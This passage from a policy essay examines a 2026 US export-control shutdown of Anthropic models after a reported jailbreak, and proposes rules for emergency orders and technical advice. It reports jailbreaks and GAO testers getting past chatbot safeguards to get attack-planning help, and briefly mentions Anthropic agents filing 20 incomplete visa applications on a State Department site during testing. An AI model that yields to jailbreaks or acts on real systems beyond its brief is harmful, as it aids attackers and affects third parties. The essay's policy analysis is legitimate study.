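Defenders object that shutting down a model that finds software flaws stops security teams as well as criminals, who may have other tools. Defenders probably lost the most when Mythos 5 was shut down, because organisations were using it to protect their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

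The loss was smaller for Fable 5 because its filters already blocked so much. Snyk's *When a Government Pulls an AI Model* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that the model refused anything "tangentially cyber related". Snyk, which sells security tools and is sympathetic to the defenders, compares the situation with npm, a service that distributes free software components. When someone finds a critical flaw in a popular component, nobody takes all of npm offline.

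The comparison is imperfect because an npm user can install a patch or remove one component, while a jailbreak affects a single model that only its developer can change.

Security experts also worried that if a government can withdraw a model because it found flaws, companies may remove that ability from future models, Axios reported. Katie Moussouris wrote that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since Anthropic's new filter interrupted more harmless programming. But the effect on Anthropic did not last, because its next model, Fable 5.1, searches for flaws for any user.

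Some researchers predicted that Chinese developers would keep building such tools and leave American defenders behind. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by late autumn, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI were releasing models with weaker offensive abilities. That weakens the prediction, but releasing weaker models does little about those people have already downloaded. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

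A government that shuts down AI products over reported vulnerabilities may receive fewer reports. A company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's product may keep quiet if it expects officials to withdraw the product, while a rival may become more eager to report one. Officials could protect the public and keep receiving reports by first restricting the product only while they test the reported vulnerability.

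In June, a two-day pause of Fable 5 would have been defensible even though the evidence was thin. The jailbreak alone did not justify including Mythos 5.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick ended the controls in two letters. The first, which let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations on 26 June, also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios, he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but he gave no details. On 30 June he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

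By then Anthropic had its new filter, which reportedly blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99 percent of the time. The company says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A patient attacker would probably still get some answers, so the filter mainly slows the attacker down and produces many blocked requests that Anthropic can notice through its monitoring. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter blocks variants.

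Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the filter blocks, but even a small increase affects many people. If users send ten million harmless programming requests a day, raising the blocked share from 1 to 2 percent interrupts another 100,000 requests. Those users still get an answer from the weaker model, so they lose quality and time but keep the service.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

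- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
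- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

It separately promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme for researchers to submit them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Only the filter addresses the flaw in Amazon's report. The commitments concern future models, and early access should make the next report much easier to check. But Anthropic did not attach dates or penalties to the commitments or explain who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of these measures might have come without a shutdown. Supporters of the order can reasonably answer that it produced a new filter and a public list of promises in 18 days.

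### What an order should state at the outset

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) includes questions about the evidence, who had prepared it, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. The members also asked what would end the restriction, when, and who would decide. An order that answered these questions on the first day would contain:

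- the reported behaviour, in enough detail for the developer's engineers to look for it, with secret material in a separate annex for staff who have clearance
- the evidence, including what government staff have not yet tested
- the legal basis, and the products and users that the order covers
- exemptions for verified defenders and for the employees who have to fix the flaw
- an end date a few days away, after which the order lapses unless an official renews it in writing
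- the test that the developer has to pass to end the order sooner
- the official who decides, and how the developer can reply.

For the invented Model K, whose jailbreak produced a list of nine flaws in hospital software, such an order might read:

> From 6 p.m. on Friday, the developer must block cybersecurity requests to Model K from users it has not verified. The developer's own staff and hospital security teams are exempt. Our staff have confirmed that a jailbreak makes the model list nine flaws in software that 400 hospitals use. Older public models find eight of them. We do not yet know whether the ninth is serious. This order ends at 6 p.m. on Monday unless the deputy minister renews it and gives reasons. It ends sooner if other public models can find the ninth flaw, or if a new filter blocks the technique and our variations of it in 300 attempts in a row. The developer can reach the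 deputy minister's office at any hour.

By the rule of three, 300 blocked attempts in a row suggest that fewer than about 1 percent get through. Including variations of the reported prompt in the test stops the developer from blocking only the exact wording in the report. A real order would also name the law that allows it.

A developer might wait out an order with a fixed end date. Officials can renew the order, though, and a written renewal makes them explain what they have learned since issuing it. By contrast, Lutnick's June letter had no end date and gave no reason for the restrictions, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy the government.

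### Whether later actions followed clearer rules

Later American decisions about models have not been much clearer. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, which it called a "short-term step" while companies and officials worked out a repeatable process. Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the voluntary framework for this in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Developers may not be able to read it either, which would make it hard to follow.

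On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its voluntary commitments to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. The commitments apply to the companies and don't set a standard for when the government may restrict a model.

In November, BIS published detailed rules on remote access to advanced chips. They apply to data centres that provide more than a stated amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, and the public has 60 days to comment, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). There is no such threshold for developers of AI models, though Mayer Brown suggested one in June, when it proposed that BIS publish a control with technical parameters for every developer.

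The November rule also removed the listed control on model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had not enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS can still notify individual companies about restricted uses of chips, but its authority to restrict remote access this way remains uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules.

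The European Union has the clearest sequence of steps. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also demand that a developer reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, a Commission spokesman said in September, quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Companies can therefore roughly predict the next step, but "extreme cases" is a vague threshold, and a step-by-step process may be too slow for a flaw that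 attackers are already using.

China has also announced criteria in advance. Its Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and Chinese companies began reducing those abilities while the ban was still a draft. The proposal may also restrict models that officials consider "world-leading", a criterion that gives developers little guidance.

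An American case from the same year had a much calmer outcome. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that each supplied usable information about a bombing or an attack on the power grid in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its methods, published the companies' responses and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the models. GAO cannot withdraw a model, so its restraint proves little about how ministers would have acted. Still, its investigators tested the safeguards themselves, stated the limits of their evidence and let the companies respond before publication.

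## Where technical staff sit and how much their judgement counts

In July 2026, members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs pressed Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, on whether it had made its own analysis of Fable 5 before the Commerce Department restricted the model. He replied that another part of the department, CAISI, did the assessment, S&P Global reports.

The Commerce office that can restrict a model therefore depends on testers who work elsewhere and have no such power. This arrangement could work if BIS had to consult CAISI before sending a letter, but Kessler mentioned no such duty. He said the letter had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences.

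### CAISI's part before the order

No public account describes CAISI working on Amazon's report before Lutnick's letter went out on 12 June. Press reports list nobody from CAISI in that day's talks, and reports of a government check on Amazon's finding name the NSA. CAISI's staff may already have known the model, since Anthropic said the US government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, though it didn't name the office. Anthropic also says that by the end of June, CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards both before and after it improved them.

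An October article makes this absence more puzzling. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item based on a story in The Information, reports that about six months earlier, around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. If they accepted, Cairncross was already helping to run the government's testing office when he convened the talks over Amazon's warning, and he could easily have consulted its staff. Perhaps he did and nobody has reported it. He may also have preferred the NSA, which had already tested Mythos.

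Kessler may have meant that CAISI had judged the risks of Fable 5, or only that judging such risks is CAISI's job. The second reading fits better, because members had asked him about BIS. Congress could settle the matter by asking for the date of the first CAISI document that mentions Amazon's finding.

### What gives advice its weight

Technical advice affects a decision when the adviser is present while officials are still deciding, has seen the evidence, is sure to be heard, and can give an unwelcome answer without risking their career. If any of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. A specialist who hears only a minister's summary, for instance, can say little about how serious the vulnerability is.

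In October 2009 Britain's Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had publicly criticised ministers for overriding the council's advice on cannabis. Johnson argued that nobody could be a government adviser and also campaign against government policy. The concern was reasonable, but several council members resigned in protest. After the dispute, in 2010, the government published principles for scientific advice. Ministers remain free to reject a committee's advice, but they should normally meet its chair first and should publicly explain their decision.

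No public account mentions a similar rule for "is informed" letters in the United States. Protection for American technical staff also looks weak. The former officials who described CAISI's situation to the Associated Press in November asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there. In April the administration had hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which gives no reason for the dismissal. The firing is therefore not evidence that anyone punished him for his advice, though it would make a careful applicant hesitate.

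The same month, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, blamed much of the dysfunction at BIS on its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff" (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*, 2026). She is a political opponent of those leaders and was talking about chip exports, but if she was right, the staff best placed to question the June letter already had reason to keep quiet.

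### The testing offices compared

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. BIS, which enforces the department's export rules, is asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement alone, S&P Global reports. That is thirty times CAISI's budget.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Chris Fall, its second director of the year, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of its parent institute, NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

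| Office | Money and staff | Power over a public model | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | $10 million a year; acting director since July | None | By agreement with developers |
| NSA | Classified | None, though it sets security requirements for classified and military networks | Tested Mythos; reportedly checked Amazon's finding |
| CISA | About 40% of posts vacant in key areas in late 2025 | None, though it can order federal civilian agencies to patch their systems | Not publicly known |
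| UK AISI | About $80 million a year, judging by the American comparison | None | By agreement; tested Fable 5 before launch |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, evaluate a model and, in extreme cases, have it withdrawn | Can require it by law |

The CISA figure comes from the Daily Herald's description of an internal memo that the agency's acting director wrote in November. The figure is a year old, and CISA planned to hire, so the gap may have narrowed. Axios reported in June that several people had also left the White House's cyber staff within a few weeks.

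The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can both test a model and restrict it. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The office may then use its powers to investigate, but the law doesn't oblige it to act. Nobody has yet seen the office handle a flaw that attackers were already using.

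Putting testers and enforcers in one body gives developers a reason to be less frank. A developer can show UK AISI a weakness without much fear because the institute can't ban anything, which probably helps explain why it gets to test models before release. A company that deals with the EU AI Office has to assume that an engineer's frank answer might become evidence in a case. CAISI is between the two. It has no powers, but it shares a department with BIS, and Kessler has reminded companies that BIS can restrict their models. Developers might well share less with CAISI for that reason, but they haven't visibly done so yet, and Anthropic promised the government more access after the June order.

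### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. According to the announcement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

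All four hold law degrees. Clayton studied engineering before law school, Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor helped to build a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Nothing in these biographies suggests that any of them could test a claim about an AI model. Ministers rarely can, so their staff matter more, but the administration has not named the force's technical staff. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael oversees the Pentagon's research staff, so they can easily consult the NSA's specialists. However, as Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, CISA has no visible part in the force. CISA's staff know the hospitals, water companies and local governments that an AI-assisted attack would probably hit.

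Clayton has been clearer about the force's aims than its methods. On 17 October he said that a central priority was to establish how AI companies report incidents, and that the force was considering making reporting mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up its own task force in November to work with Clayton's against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI.

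In October the White House also planned to bring over three senior CAISI officials, who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CNA reports. By November, CAISI's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

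This has some advantages. Cairncross would have found it much harder to leave out CAISI's testers in June if they had worked down the corridor from him. The Associated Press reports that supporters expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that the industry or the president dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, adds that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

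The staff could work in the White House and still publish results under the centre's own name, which would make it harder for anyone to alter a finding quietly. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so although its testers now work near the decision, outsiders no longer have a public record to check whether officials listened to them.

Companies are meanwhile setting up their own checks. On 3 December the force met the six companies that had signed September's voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to have an external auditor and an internal team monitoring model safety by the end of the year, and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor, and developers can limit what outside evaluators see. Logan Koepke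 of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies are encouraged to run their own checks. Government testing is still needed because when a minister receives a report about a company's model, someone the company doesn't pay has to check it.

### Outside experts

In June, the Commerce Department could already consult outsiders through BIS's technical advisory committees, where industry specialists and officials advise on export rules. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report, serves on the Information Systems committee, according to Luta Security. No public account mentions Commerce asking her or the committee about the report before the order. The committees meet a few times a year and would have been far too slow to consult on a Friday afternoon, but an official could have phoned one or two members.

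Moussouris has also seen officials consult specialists too late. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. She writes that the wording was so broad it accidentally covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. This is her own account, which she uses to argue against the Fable 5 controls. The episode also supports a milder conclusion, since the controls survived once specialists had helped to narrow them.

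Administration officials had legitimate reasons to question Moussouris's review, because besides describing the report, her post called the order "misguided" and urged the government to lift it. An official could have accepted her account of what the researchers did and rejected her policy advice. Calling her a "radical Democrat" instead gives other specialists a reason to refuse when the government asks for help, and those who still agree are more likely to share its politics already.

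Advisory bodies can also lose their members. A 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private specialists investigated serious security failures. Its first report, in 2022, covered the Log4Shell vulnerability. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to government email accounts. The board had no power to compel evidence. Some security experts thought that members with jobs at technology companies could not fairly judge rivals or customers, and wanted full-time investigators. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

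Consulting several outsiders helps only if they can make different mistakes. If five experts each judge correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same test results from the developer, they will tend to be wrong together, and five opinions are worth little more than one. A government that wants outside advice in an emergency should therefore choose a group beforehand, record each member's clients and investments, clear some of them for secret material, and give them the original transcript.

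### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US government agency finds a software flaw that nobody else knows about, officials already have a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer, so that everyone gets a patch, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on adversaries. The decision involves both technical and political judgement. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017.

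A review board takes the decision. Its members come from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA acts as secretariat. The members have to weigh four sets of considerations:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether a patch would reach users
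- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
- the effect on the government's relations with industry if people learned that it had kept the flaw
- the effect on relations with other countries.

The secretariat notifies the members within one business day of receiving a flaw. They have five business days to object to the submitting agency's recommendation, and if they disagree, they have seven more to look for a consensus. If they can't reach one, they vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it has to reconsider within a year.

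These deadlines are too long for a jailbreak report, since they add up to 13 business days, about as long as the Fable 5 controls lasted. The process also deals with flaws that the government wants to keep secret, whereas the developer of a jailbroken model usually needs to know at once. Its other weaknesses are that the agency running the secretariat is among those with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, some flaws from foreign partners are exempt, and outsiders rarely learn what the board decided. A government tally for 2023 listed 39 disclosed flaws but not the number the agencies had kept secret.

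Its design is still better than what Anthropic faced in June. The members and criteria are fixed before any case arises, so an official who dislikes a company can't choose who attends. Every department with a stake has to state a position, and a department that loses can appeal. Officials could apply the same design to jailbreaks, with deadlines measured in hours. CAISI or the NSA would report what it had tested, BIS would propose a measure, and Treasury, State, Defense and CISA would have until the evening to object. If that was too slow, a short restriction could take effect first and lapse unless the group confirmed it.

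### Exercises, dissent and review

People who have never met tend to misunderstand each other in a crisis, and an exercise lets those misunderstandings happen when nothing is at stake. In June 2024 CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. An exercise for the problem that arose in June 2026 would also need to include the ministers, since they had to interpret the word "jailbreak" under pressure. The organisers could give them an alarming call on a Friday morning and a baseline comparison that evening, and see whether anyone asks for the comparison before it arrives.

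Written dissent preserves a minority's reasons, but officials can still overlook them. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose staff included the government's leading centrifuge specialists, correctly thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The classified estimate recorded the department's disagreement, but the public version mentioned only that some specialists held another view, without naming the department. Anyone who records a dissent for a minister should therefore add who holds it and what that person has worked on.

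A later review would not have to wait for declassification. For the June order, an inspector could find out whether anybody compared Fable 5 with other models before the letter went out, what the NSA tested, when CAISI first saw the report, and who decided to include Mythos 5. Congress has asked about the order, but Kessler would not even confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concerns. A reviewer should have access to the documents and a duty to publish.

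The reviewer should also examine reports that officials did not act on. Reviewing only unnecessary shutdowns will teach officials to ignore reports, and reviewing only attacks that someone had warned about will teach them to shut everything down.

### Questions that experts can't answer

There are good reasons not to give technical staff the last word. Voters can remove a president who takes away a useful product or leaves a hospital unprotected, but they have no say over who works at CAISI. The people who best understand a leading model often work for its developer, or may hope to. If testers had a veto, lobbyists would target them, and staff who knew that one sentence in their report would decide the matter might write it to fit the outcome they wanted.

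Experts also disagree, sometimes because they are answering different questions. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly stated that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption that future quantum computers can't break. Some coverage presented this as a contradiction, but ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam as saying the two statements were "answering different questions". Today's encryption is safe for now, but adversaries are copying encrypted messages to read years later, so people with long-lasting secrets should act early.

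In CNA's account, the White House repeated only the reassuring assessment in its statement the next day. Someone who handles military secrets would have needed the other assessment. When a minister asks "Is it safe?", the answer depends on how the expert interprets the question.

In the same episode, agencies quickly gave public technical advice in their own names, which neither the NSA nor CAISI did in June. Anthropic had shown its results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. The agencies consulted the companies behind the discoveries when making their assessment, so it was not fully independent.

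A technical veto would also conceal a political choice. In the invented example of a flaw with a 30 percent chance of being severe, restricting access has an expected cost of 17 a day and withdrawing the model costs 20, so a minister who accepts those figures should restrict access. A minister who thinks customers can easily do without the model, and puts the cost of withdrawal at 10, should withdraw it. Both accept the staff's estimate of the risk but disagree about how much a lost day of service matters. Technical training doesn't settle that question, and a tester who writes "this model must come down" has answered it for them.

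| Question in the June case | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the technique work, and how often? | Technical staff |
| Can other public models do the same without it? | Technical staff |
| Has anyone misused it? | The developer's engineers, with government staff checking their search |
| How likely is a serious attack this week? | Technical staff and intelligence analysts, as a range |
| How much lost work by defenders is a lower risk worth? | Officials |
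| Should foreign users lose access while Americans keep it? | Officials, once staff have explained whether the developer can tell them apart |
| Can the government still trust this company? | Officials, who should give it as a reason if it is one |

Officials sometimes have to answer the technical questions themselves, because no test is ready and the harm could come that night. They should record that their answers are guesses. Technical staff often have useful things to say about the lower rows. A tester who knows that defenders rely on a model can describe what those defenders would lose, as long as the minister can tell which parts are measurements and which are opinion.

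Some choices have little to do with testing. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton told CNBC in September that pausing AI development would be a bad strategy because other countries are continuing. Specialists can estimate how far behind those countries are, but how much risk Americans should accept to stay ahead is a question for elected officials.

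The last row of the table probably mattered most in June because of the quarrel over access to Mythos, which no CAISI result could have resolved. If Lutnick's letter had mentioned the quarrel, Anthropic would have known on the first night that the government wanted more than a better filter.
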